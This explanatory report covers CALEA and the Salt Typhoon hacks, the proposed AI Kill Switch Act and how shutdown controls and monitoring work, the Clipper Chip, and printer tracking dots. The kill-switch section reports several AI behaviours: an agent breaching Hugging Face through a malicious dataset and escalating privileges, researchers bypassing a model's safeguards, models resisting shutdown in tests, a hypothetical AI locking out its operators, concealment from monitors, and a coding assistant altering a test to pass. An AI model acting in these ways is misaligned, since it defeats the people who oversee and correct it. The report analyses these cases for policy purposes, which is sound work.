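Three trade associations representing phone, wireless and cable companies asked the FCC in February 2025 to withdraw the ruling. They called its requirements "onerous and vague", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Groups Ask FCC to Rescind Certain Cybersecurity Regulations*. In October they described steps carriers had taken since the attacks, including faster security updates, tighter access controls and more active searches for intruders. On 20 November 2025 the FCC voted 2 to 1 to rescind the ruling and abandon the proposed rules.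 Chairman Brendan Carr and Commissioner Olivia Trusty voted in favour, and Commissioner Anna Gomez voted against.

The majority had three legal objections. Section 105 refers to switching premises, but the ruling covered entire companies. Courts have interpreted "interception" to mean acquiring a communication in transit, but measures such as stronger passwords also protect stored data. Finally, the FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules it has adopted, because Congress appears to have left enforcement of the statute itself to the courts.

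Carr also argued that the ruling would not work because it did not tell carriers which weaknesses to fix first and applied the same standard to companies of very different sizes. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* added that unnamed cyber officials from the previous administration had considered the ruling counterproductive because it would discourage cooperation. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the trade associations welcomed the vote, saying that it preserved the agility they needed to respond to complex threats.

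*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* read section 105 as requiring carriers to secure their systems, and held that the FCC had authority to implement that duty. Gomez wrote that voluntary cooperation was valuable but had not prevented Salt Typhoon. Without a standard, she argued, nobody could tell after the next breach which safeguards a carrier should have had. She had offered to work with the majority on new rules, but it had declined.

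Cantwell doubted that the voluntary measures had worked. In June she had asked the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon for documents showing that their companies had removed the hackers, and five months later neither company had supplied them. She also pointed out that the FCC acknowledged in its draft order that attackers were still exploiting some of the same vulnerabilities.

The majority had the stronger legal argument on at least one point. The statute includes the words "switching premises", and Gomez quoted them without explaining how the duty could extend beyond those premises. But this supports a narrower rule, and the FCC adopted no rule at all. The order says the proper way to implement CALEA is to propose rules and invite comment, yet it cancelled the one proposal that would have started that process.

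The two sides disagreed less about security than their language suggests. Carriers said they were already updating equipment faster and reviewing access controls, much as the January ruling had asked. The dispute was over whether anyone could compel them to continue. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* promised monitoring, enforcement and future rules "where appropriate". Section 105 and the FCC's older rules under it remain in force, but on the majority's reading, section 105 would not cover the theft of stored information from a wiretap system, the part of the Salt Typhoon breach that the FBI has confirmed. CALEA's separate duty to protect information about surveillance might cover it, but that duty also depends on enforcement, which the Department of Justice had never sought as of 2006.

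### What happened in 2026

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on one of its own surveillance networks. Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026) identifies it as the Digital Collection System Network, which holds records of the numbers that surveillance targets call and are called by. According to Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026), the intruders probably exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance, and investigators suspect them of links to China. The government classed the breach as a "major incident". A rule that protects only the company's end of an access system, such as a security duty on carriers, would not have protected this network, because it belongs to the agency that receives the data.

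In November Gallagher revealed that the government had known about serious weaknesses in phone networks before Salt Typhoon became public. A report commissioned by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency found "major structural vulnerabilities" in June 2022, and the agency withheld it from the public for four years. Wyden argued that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. That is hard to establish, because fixing SS7, one of the weaknesses in the report, would not have kept the hackers out by itself, though broader standards might have.

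Congress is now considering a voluntary approach. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) describes a September bill by Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican. A group drawn from government and industry would have 18 months after the bill's passage to write recommended practices for telecommunications companies, and would review them every two years or after a major incident. Companies could choose whether to follow the practices and whether to have an outside assessor certify their compliance. Cruz said that this was better than "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated". His criticism also applies to CALEA's wiretap requirements, which the bill would leave compulsory.

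### Why security falls behind

Police notice when a wiretap fails and can complain to the carrier. Nobody complains about a weak password on the same system until someone exploits it, and even then the carrier may not discover the intrusion. So if a law requires access but leaves security to the company's judgement, the access will tend to keep working while its security falls behind as the surrounding technology changes.

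The American record supports this prediction. The Greek case is a related warning, because Vodafone received the copying function without the program that would have recorded its use. Two cases can't show how often such problems happen. The prediction would look weaker if carriers proved that they had removed Salt Typhoon and then kept similar groups out for several years under voluntary arrangements.

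For AI, the prediction applies to features that give someone privileged access, such as a remote shutdown control or a store of users' logs. It doesn't apply to visible labels on pictures, which give nobody access. Developers change their systems much faster than telephone companies replaced switches, so a security standard written only when the feature is introduced would go out of date sooner. A law requiring such access would need to provide for repeated security tests and give a regulator clear power to act on the results, including where the access leads into the government's own computers.

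## Would a required shutdown capability work, or would it be a backdoor?

A required shutdown capability would probably work on a hosted model if the provider noticed the problem in time. The requirement alone would give attackers few new ways in, because providers can already shut down their own services. But the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would also let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown, and the more serious objections are to that power.

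### What the bill requires

The bill before the U.S. Congress covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others, for instance as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions annually.

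A company that builds its product on someone else's model can also meet this definition. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that this makes the bill broader than the state AI safety laws passed so far. She expected the revenue threshold to exclude ordinary businesses that just use a chatbot.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

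- stop inference, the computation by which a model produces its output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS has identified as a risk
- shut the system down

The bill doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. It also lists milder measures, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup. DHS would only have to consider this graduated response when writing the rule, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the act would establish it.

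Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and the same term determines when DHS can order a shutdown. Only one of the four kinds of covered incident has a threshold for harm. It covers unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, which means the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition could include a coding assistant that alters a test so that its faulty program passes.

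The Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to take proportionate action if the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Once ordered, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The order stays in force while the request is pending. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no test for lifting one.

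The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would lose more than $20 million a day by shutting it down completely. The fine alone might not be enough to make such a company comply, though DHS could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

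Another provision could weaken the requirement by excusing violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore pay no penalty.

The timetable is also risky. The binding rule is due after 90 days, but DHS has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown. Companies could have to comply before seeing the government's technical advice, a problem that also arose under CALEA.

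On 18 November, with the bill still in the House Homeland Security Committee, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the bill lapses in January, he can reintroduce it as one of the leaders who set the agenda of the new Democratic House.

California came close to imposing a similar duty in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a means of full shutdown in place before they began training any model that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them. CyberScoop's commentary *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* makes much the same objection to the federal bill's thresholds.

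### The two incidents its sponsors cite

The first incident is the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. An AI agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It then gained wider privileges and moved through the company's internal systems, taking tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI said the agent had used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability.

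The bill might not have applied to this incident. It exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. DHS could argue that the exemption ended when the agent left the test, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But OpenAI could have answered that the incident still fell under "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident explains the bill's timing and publicity better than its wording.

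In the second incident, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

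Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", but it isn't clear that the bill's emergency power would have been available. DHS could issue an order only after a covered incident, and the researchers had reported a way around a safeguard, not a system that had escaped control.

The June order also showed that Anthropic could already withdraw a model from every customer, though no law required it to have that capability. But it lacked a control precise enough to carry out the order as written. That is a reason to take the bill's graduated measures seriously, because a company that can only shut a model down completely has to do so even when the danger comes from a few users.

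### What a shutdown stops

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly sends requests to a model and carries out the steps the model chooses, such as running code or opening a web page. The provider of a hosted model can halt an agent that uses it by refusing the agent's next request. The agent then can't use that model to make new decisions, but anything it has already started may continue.

The bill's measures therefore differ in what they leave running:

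| Measure | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | All further output from the model | Programs that an agent has already started on other computers |
| End user access | Customers' requests | The company's own internal use |
| Suspend an account | One customer's requests | The same person's use through another account or another company's model |
| Slow the system | Some of its work | A harmful task, at a lower speed |
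| Disable a capability, such as web access | Actions that need it | Harmful use that doesn't need it |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that are new in the latest version | Faults that both versions share |

A company can stop a model without deleting it. The bill requires the company to keep the weights so that investigators can examine what went wrong, and the company can restart the service from them later. A thief could steal the stored weights, so the company still needs to protect them after a shutdown.

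OpenAI has built the best-documented system of this kind. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that it could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system tracks every research job that runs a model, including training, testing and data processing, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the steps. When monitoring software finds a problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay can be up to 35 seconds because the software keeps temporary copies of earlier permissions. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

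The 35-second figure is for research jobs, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing its public services. Stopping a research job also affects far fewer people. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model after a small group of staff saw it fail in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company added new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. No customers depended on that model.

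Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the time it can take to notice a problem. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack. If they were spread evenly over 48 hours, only three or four would have occurred every 35 seconds. A faster switch would have made little difference unless someone had decided to use it, and Hugging Face could hardly have asked the provider to intervene because it didn't know which model was behind the attack.

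Detecting problems also takes substantial computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to produce output. The system checks a model's reasoning before it acts and tracks its internal state, and an automated investigator examines anything suspicious. The bill requires companies to have the switch and to report incidents they become aware of, but it doesn't require any of this monitoring, so a company could comply and still miss the problems that would give it reason to use the switch.

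Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, so the control must not depend on the model's cooperation. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI system that locks its operators out by changing the passwords on its own servers. OpenAI's arrangement offers some protection against that because the software running the model checks permission without involving the model. This works only while the model can't alter that software or move to computers that don't run it.

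### The argument from the Clipper Chip

Opponents of the bill cite the Clipper Chip as a precedent. The Clinton administration proposed it in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls and data while still giving investigators access. The National Security Agency developed the encryption, and the government would have held a copy of each chip's key. Technology companies and civil liberties groups objected that anyone who discovered or compromised this access could use it too. The plan was effectively dead by 1996, according to National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026).

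The chip attached a block of data to each conversation, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, from which investigators could recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who testified about CALEA three decades later, found a flaw in it. The receiving chip checked the field's authenticity with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try false fields until the chip accepted one, then hold an encrypted conversation that the government could not read.

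The flaw let users shut the government out and did not let anyone read other people's calls, so CyberScoop's commentary is misleading when it says the flaw let unauthorised people exploit the backdoor. The flaw is an example of circumvention, but the worry that an outsider would steal the government's access remained a prediction.

Even so, Clipper supports a strong argument against a mandated switch. The NSA had some of the world's best cryptographers and officials repeatedly vouched for the chip's security, but a single researcher found a basic flaw within about a year of the announcement. A company with 90 days to build a shutdown control for a system it updates constantly could easily make a worse mistake. An attacker would also gain more from exploiting that mistake than from exploiting Clipper's flaw. CyberScoop points out that AI agents are entering banking, power grids and water systems,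 so one control could affect all of them at once. And because federal law would require the control, every attacker would know that each large American provider has one.

The main reply to the backdoor objection is that the provider of a hosted model can already shut it down at any time. Clipper, by contrast, would have given a third party access to conversations it otherwise could not have read. Under the bill, DHS would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out. The bill wouldn't connect DHS to the provider's computers, so there need be no government password for an intruder to steal.

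The damage would also be different. CyberScoop concedes that Clipper threatened the confidentiality of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. A provider can restart a service but can't make a stolen message secret again. Customers also notice an outage at once, while the Greek ministers whose phones were tapped had no way of knowing. A spy would therefore gain little from a shutdown control, though a saboteur or an extortionist might gain a lot.

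This reply is convincing for the basic ability to turn a service off, but weaker for controls that companies would have to add. Bhargava said some existing technology lacks the functions the bill calls for and that building them would be costly. A tool that can slow one kind of task or cut off one pattern of use across millions of accounts is new software with privileged access, and it can have its own flaws.

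A provider would also have to decide what happens if the switch breaks. OpenAI's Control Room blocks model output if the system goes down or someone tampers with it. In research, a false stop usually only delays an experiment. If a provider built its public service the same way, an attacker could cause an outage by damaging the switch, without learning to operate it. If the service instead kept running when the switch failed, an attacker could disable the switch and then misuse the model. Spare copies of the switch would make either attack harder, but the provider would still have to choose between these two risks.

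### What a government order would add

Letting the government order a shutdown adds a new way for one to happen by mistake. The definition of loss of control is broad enough that officials could treat behaviour that harmed nobody as a covered incident. The duty to act proportionately should then rule out a full shutdown, but the Secretary decides what is proportionate, and the company must obey while it objects. An order could also be forged. Because disobeying could bring a fine of $20 million a day, an employee who receives an urgent message that appears to come from DHS has a strong reason to comply before checking it. The bill contains no procedure for authenticating an order, though DHS could include one in its rules.

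With or without the bill, an intruder could use stolen credentials to take over the account of an employee who operates the controls. The bill does little to reduce that danger, because it requires a shutdown capability but doesn't require companies to protect it or test its security. DHS could cover security in its voluntary standards. CALEA's history suggests that under this arrangement the control will keep working while its security falls behind. However, CyberScoop bases its case against the bill on Clipper and cites no instance of an attacker triggering an AI provider's stop controls.

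The government could also use the power to put pressure on a company or its customers. After an incident, DHS can order the suspension of a single user whom it considers likely to break the law or even the company's terms of service. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill gives the user no right of appeal. Only the company can ask for reconsideration or go to court, and it may not want to fight over one account.

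The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests how the government might pressure the companies themselves. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic 72 hours to remove the limits on military use of its Claude models. If it refused, it would lose a $200 million contract and the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth carried out the threat three days later, according to National Law Review. The DHS power would be narrower because it depends on a covered incident, but the official who decides whether an incident has occurred also decides the company's first appeal.

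In the court case that followed, a federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). That reasoning bears directly on shutdown controls. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

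The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a form of the influence that the Pentagon objected to. It makes no exception for government customers, so a provider would have to be able to cut off a military office. The Act is compatible with the Pentagon's position if the Pentagon fears only a company that acts on its own initiative, but a company that can stop a model on DHS's orders can also stop it without them. The military could avoid the problem by running a copy on its own computers, but then the company could no longer shut down the model in some of the uses where a malfunction could do the most harm.

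Foreign buyers can use the Pentagon's argument too. If an American vendor's influence over its model is a risk to the American military, a European ministry has at least as much reason to worry about it. CyberScoop asks what foreign government would want American agents that come with a remote kill switch, and notes that Europe is already developing alternatives. Foreign buyers have reason for this distrust even without the bill, since the Commerce Department's order in June was aimed specifically at foreign nationals and took effect without any kill switch law.

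The bill might even reassure some of these customers, since it ties an emergency order to a defined incident and not to anyone's nationality. But it wouldn't limit the Commerce Department's export powers, so foreign customers would still be exposed to the kind of order they faced in June, as well as to the DHS power.

Other governments can't solve the problem just by passing a similar law. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The headline's point is that a British switch would not protect Britain from systems developed in the United States.

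Outages in essential services may be the most serious risk, because they could follow from a justified order as well as a mistaken one. Suppose a water utility uses an agent to schedule its pumps, and DHS stops the underlying model after an incident at a bank. Within minutes, the utility would need another way to run the pumps. DHS must consider such disruption when it writes its rules, but the section on emergency orders doesn't repeat that duty. It requires the company to notify users only after DHS has issued the order.

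A backup protects the utility only if its staff have prepared and tested it beforehand. An earlier version of the same model may respond differently to the same instructions, or share the fault that led to the shutdown. Bhargava said that some businesses already ask AI suppliers for contract terms that let them stop a system themselves. Those terms help when an agent misbehaves, but a customer that suddenly loses its agent needs a second supplier or staff who can still do the work by hand.

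### Who should hold the power

Lawyers who have written about these proposals worry more about who controls the switch and how they may use it than about its engineering. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) found it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. The bill clearly specifies only who would trigger it, the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary would decide what to shut off based on what seems proportionate. The bill lists incidents that would justify a shutdown, but "loss of control" is so broad that the Secretary would also decide much of when to act.

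Having no statute is not obviously safer. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare after the June order that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. The bill would at least list triggers, require a report to Congress after each order and provide a route to court. But the public would see less of the process, because nonpublic information that companies give DHS under the bill would be exempt from freedom of information laws.

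An order would be most useful against a provider that refused to stop a dangerous model. That could happen, because a shutdown costs the provider revenue and it may disagree about the danger. But neither incident the sponsors cite involved a refusal. OpenAI itself disclosed its part in the attack, and Anthropic went further than the Commerce Department's order required. The argument for the order therefore depends on a situation that hasn't yet arisen, though no refusal is needed to justify keeping a working switch.

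Congress could also require the capability now but make the government go to a judge before using it, as the police must before a wiretap under CALEA. An agent can do a great deal of harm while the government prepares its court filing. A short emergency order that lapsed after a few days unless a judge extended it would address most of that concern. Under the bill as written, a company's service could be offline for months before the company won in the D.C. Circuit.

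## What did printer tracking dots achieve?

Tracking dots let police trace a counterfeit banknote to the individual colour laser printer or copier that produced it. Most of the industry adopted them at little public expense, and manufacturers kept using them after the public learned of them. But there is no public count of the counterfeiters they helped to catch. By 2005, laser printers and copiers produced less than 4 percent by value of the fake money passed in the United States. Inkjet printers, which have no known code of this kind, produced about half.

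### How the dots encode a serial number

A Xerox DocuColor machine prints a coded grid of yellow dots, 15 columns wide and eight rows high, on every colour page. It repeats the grid across the page, so a fragment of the page can be enough to read the code. The dots are too small and pale for most people to notice, but they look black under blue light. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains how to read them.

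Each column represents a number. The top row is for error checking, and the seven rows below it are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number is the sum of the values of the rows that contain a dot. Seven rows can represent anything from 0 to 127, which is enough for two decimal digits. The serial number takes up three or four columns, and other columns hold the date and time.

The code uses odd parity, which means that every column must contain an odd number of dots. If the number itself produces an even count, the printer adds a dot in the top row. Take the serial number 00654321. The printer splits it into the pairs 00, 65, 43 and 21 and puts them in columns 14, 13, 12 and 11, counting from the left:

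| Column | Value | Rows with a dot | Dots for the value | Parity dot in the top row? | Total dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 00 | None | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 13 | 65 | 64 + 1 | 2 | Yes | 3 |
| 12 | 43 | 32 + 8 + 2 + 1 | 4 | Yes | 5 |
| 11 | 21 | 16 + 4 + 1 | 3 | No | 3 |

The leftmost column of the grid checks the rows in the same way. If someone reading the page overlooks the dot worth 4 in column 11, the 21 becomes 17, and the result, 00654317, still looks like a valid serial number. But column 11 and the row worth 4 now each have an even number of dots, so the mistake must be where they cross.

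The code contains a serial number but no name, so police need help to link it to a person. One manufacturer told TechNewsWorld that it assists investigators when they ask. Dutch police traced printers through the chain of sellers, according to the European digital rights network EDRi. Police could still find only a shared machine, since many DocuColors were in copy shops, though the date and time in the code might help to show who had used it.

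Forensic examiners can also look for the unintended flaws that a printer leaves on a page, but these usually identify only the model, according to *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher et al., 2018). A popular model may have thousands of owners, so the dots helped investigators by identifying the individual printer.

### How the feature spread without a law

In 1985, well before most people had seen a colour copier, a committee of the US National Research Council warned that copiers and scanner-printer combinations would bring many new people into counterfeiting. This could create "an intractable enforcement problem", according to the council's *Conclusions and Recommendations from Previous National Materials Advisory Board Reports*.

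In January 1993 the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, joined with European banknote printers and Australia to set up a study group on the problem. The group negotiated with the Japan Business Machine Makers Association, whose members made all the world's colour copiers, according to a summary that the group's chairman enclosed in a letter to Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve (Armand, 1995). An agreement with the association could therefore cover the entire market without legislation.

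The fullest history of what followed is *Tracking dots in printers*, an online account based on government documents. It describes a "voluntary arrangement" that seems to have begun in 1993 and says that some 23 countries were receiving decoding software by 1998. It attributes the American documents to the Federal Reserve, but they came from the Treasury's Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US banknotes. The bureau released them in December 2008, after EFF had sent requests to ten agencies.

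The papers support much of this history, but less firmly than it suggests. The summary sent to Greenspan says that the manufacturers had "voluntarily developed" a tracing system, and that a law might be needed to keep out imported copiers and scanners without adequate protection against counterfeiting. But the manufacturers had already provided tracing and were resisting a different technology, in which copiers would use microwaves to detect special fibres in banknote paper. The idea of an import ban is therefore better evidence of general pressure on the industry than of pressure to add the dots.

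The starting date is also uncertain. Armand wrote only that the system was "already operational" in July 1995. FindLaw, citing press reports from 2004, traced the practice back nearly two decades to a programme devised by the US Secret Service. *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007), a set of slides about the codes, suggests that the Secret Service may have negotiated privately with manufacturers in the 1980s. Both dates could be right if some companies began marking pages before the association organised a common system.

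The figure of 23 countries is plausible. The first page of the *Distribution list of the Tracing System* names 11 recipients between May and September 1998, including Morocco's gendarmerie and the Reserve Bank of Australia. A year earlier, the manufacturers had planned for 22 countries at first and 30 eventually.

It is less certain that the software read the yellow dots. The online history treats "bitmap", the software's name, as another name for the dots. But in a letter to the Secret Service, the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) discussed an upgrade to the bitmap system and separately reported that nothing had changed in the "Add-Dot tracing system". These were apparently two systems, and the letter doesn't explain how either marked a page. The European documents are also unclear. In 2003 the Council of the European Union agreed to fund a "BITMAP intelligence centre" at Europol,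 the EU's police agency. The passage quoted in *Tracking dots in printers* describes the technique as identifying "offset processes", a term for printing on commercial presses, and doesn't mention dots.

The manufacturers' draft rules from 1997 tightly restricted access to the software. Only a central bank or national police headquarters could apply. The association would confirm the applicant's identity through the study group or an embassy in Japan, then send one master set on floppy disk. The recipient had to promise to keep track of every copy. The package included a list of contacts at the manufacturers, who would identify the specific copier free of charge, according to a summary faxed by Stone (1998), an official at the bureau. The manufacturers didn't always respond as quickly as the police wanted. The 1997 letter mentions concerns about response times, and minutes sent out by the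 Bank for International Settlements (1998) include a reminder for delegates to report any manufacturer that was slow to provide information.

Tracing cost governments very little. The association paid for the software until 1997, when it asked each country for 500,000 yen, or about $4,000. Its draft budget for maintaining and distributing the software was 29 million yen over six years, roughly $240,000. That excludes the cost of building the feature into each machine, which the manufacturers bore. By comparison, the US government spent $450 million on CALEA. The manufacturers could add tracing as they designed new models, and the papers contain no plan to alter machines already in use.

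### How the secret came out

The codes stayed secret until 2004, when German campaigners gave Canon a Big Brother Award, a mock prize for invading people's privacy, because the company added a hidden code to every printout. Dutch police then admitted that they used such codes. According to EDRi, the Dutch economics minister agreed that manufacturers should inform their customers but did not require them to.

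People who knew the dots existed still needed a way to read them, and Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could. A small team of EFF staff and volunteers broke the DocuColor code by comparing test pages from supporters. The code's numbers were in unencrypted binary. Once the team published its guide, anyone with a DocuColor page, a magnifying glass and a blue light could decode its dots.

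The team also looked for dots on colour laser printers from other companies. One member told Tom's Hardware that the dots appeared even on Dell printers costing as little as $299. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* records dots on most models, but on none of the 14 from Oki or the four from Samsung. Those machines may have used a mark that the testers couldn't see. In 2017 EFF warned that all recent colour laser printers probably print some kind of tracking code, whether or not they print yellow dots.

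The largest published study came from the Technical University of Dresden in 2018. Richter and colleagues examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found four code formats, including one that nobody had described before. Some of the prints came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005, so the sample included older machines. To protect whistleblowers, the researchers released a tool that decodes the dots and can also mask them. They cited Reality Winner, a former US intelligence contractor whose leaked documents carried the dots. Most manufacturers they asked about the codes declined to comment, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). One referred them to Germany's central bank and the central banks' anti-counterfeiting group, but neither could tell them anything.

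Publicity didn't stop manufacturers from printing tracking codes. No law prevents them from dropping the codes or letting customers opt out, as *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (2014) points out. Since 2015 EFF has offered to publish a statement from any manufacturer that denies marking its printouts, but its page contains none. Few buyers seem to choose a printer because it lacks a tracking code, and a manufacturer that removed the code would risk a dispute with governments to please those few.

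Publicity could still make the dots less useful. A counterfeiter who knows about them can use a different kind of printer or, now, a tool that masks the dots. The central banks' study group had recognised this danger with another of its systems, a mark on banknotes that would make copiers refuse to copy them. According to the summary that Armand sent to Greenspan, people might get round the mark if its purpose became known.

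### Did the dots reduce counterfeiting?

Digital counterfeiting grew sharply while the dots were in use. Digital equipment produced less than 1 percent of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States in 1995 and nearly 40 percent in 2002, according to the US government fact sheet *Counterfeit Deterrence* (2003). The 2006 edition gives about 52 percent for 2005. In fiscal year 2013, inkjet and laser printers produced nearly 60 percent of the $88.7 million in fake currency recovered in the country, according to Secret Service figures in Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014).

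These percentages are a poor measure of what the dots achieved, because they combine laser printers with inkjets. National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) separates the two, using Secret Service data for the 2005 fiscal year:

| How counterfeiters made the notes | Value passed in the US | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inkjet printers | $29.2 million | 52% |
| Toner machines (laser printers and copiers) | $2.2 million | 4% |
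| Offset presses | $23.5 million | 42% |
| Intaglio presses (state-sponsored) | $1.4 million | 2% |
| Total | $56.2 million | 100% |

The table covers only notes that somebody recognised as fake. The Secret Service estimated that the counterfeit money in circulation was up to five times what it recovered each year. But unless people were much better at spotting inkjet notes than toner notes, far more counterfeits were made with inkjets than with toner.

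Digital counterfeiting grew mostly through machines that, as far as anyone knows, never carried the dots, so its growth doesn't show that the dots failed. EFF knows of no printers other than colour laser and similar models that deliberately encode their serial numbers. If the dots had stopped every counterfeiter who used a toner machine in 2005, the value of fakes passed in the United States would have fallen by only 4 percent, and by less if some had switched to inkjets.

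The small toner share doesn't show that the dots succeeded either, because many small-scale counterfeiters may never have had a colour laser printer. Inkjets were cheap and already in many homes, and the typical small-scale counterfeiter used whatever was at hand. The National Research Council describes this group as young adults, with a median age of perhaps 18, who printed a few notes at a time at home or at work.

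Colour copiers had also become harder to use for counterfeiting. According to Stone, the manufacturers agreed to install detectors in every new line of colour laser copiers that went into production after 1 January 1997. The detectors recognise marks on a banknote and stop the machine from copying it. They may partly explain the low toner figure, because they block the copying before there is a counterfeit for police to trace.

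The move to inkjets is displacement in the sense that counterfeiting shifted to equipment the dots did not cover, but it is much harder to show that the dots caused the move. Digital counterfeits had already reached nearly 40 percent of the total by 2002, two years before the public learned about the codes. Some counterfeiters may have heard about tracing through arrests and trials, but most could hardly have been avoiding dots they didn't know about. The effect of the dots would be clearer if the Secret Service published annual figures for toner notes. If toner notes fell sharply after 2004 and the use of colour laser printers did not, that would suggest counterfeiters had learned to avoid those printers.

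### How many cases did they solve?

The dots could have been worthwhile without changing the total amount of counterfeiting, if they led police to counterfeiters who would otherwise have escaped. Officials and manufacturers said that tracing worked, but their surviving statements contain no numbers. Stone wrote in 1998 that the system had "proved to be a success" with a number of police forces in solving crimes or convicting counterfeiters. The manufacturers claimed in 1997 that their software had been proved to prevent counterfeiting effectively, but they made the claim in a proposal to start charging for it. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing was less enthusiastic in its covering letter, calling the proposed fee reasonable in view of the "limited usage of the software".

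The 2006 edition of the fact sheet *Counterfeit Deterrence* reports that the Secret Service made more than 3,717 arrests for counterfeiting in the United States in 2005 and seized digital equipment 584 times, but not how many of these cases began with a tracking code on a counterfeit note. It credits public education, law enforcement and better banknote design for keeping counterfeiting low, and doesn't mention tracing, although the dots were public knowledge by then.

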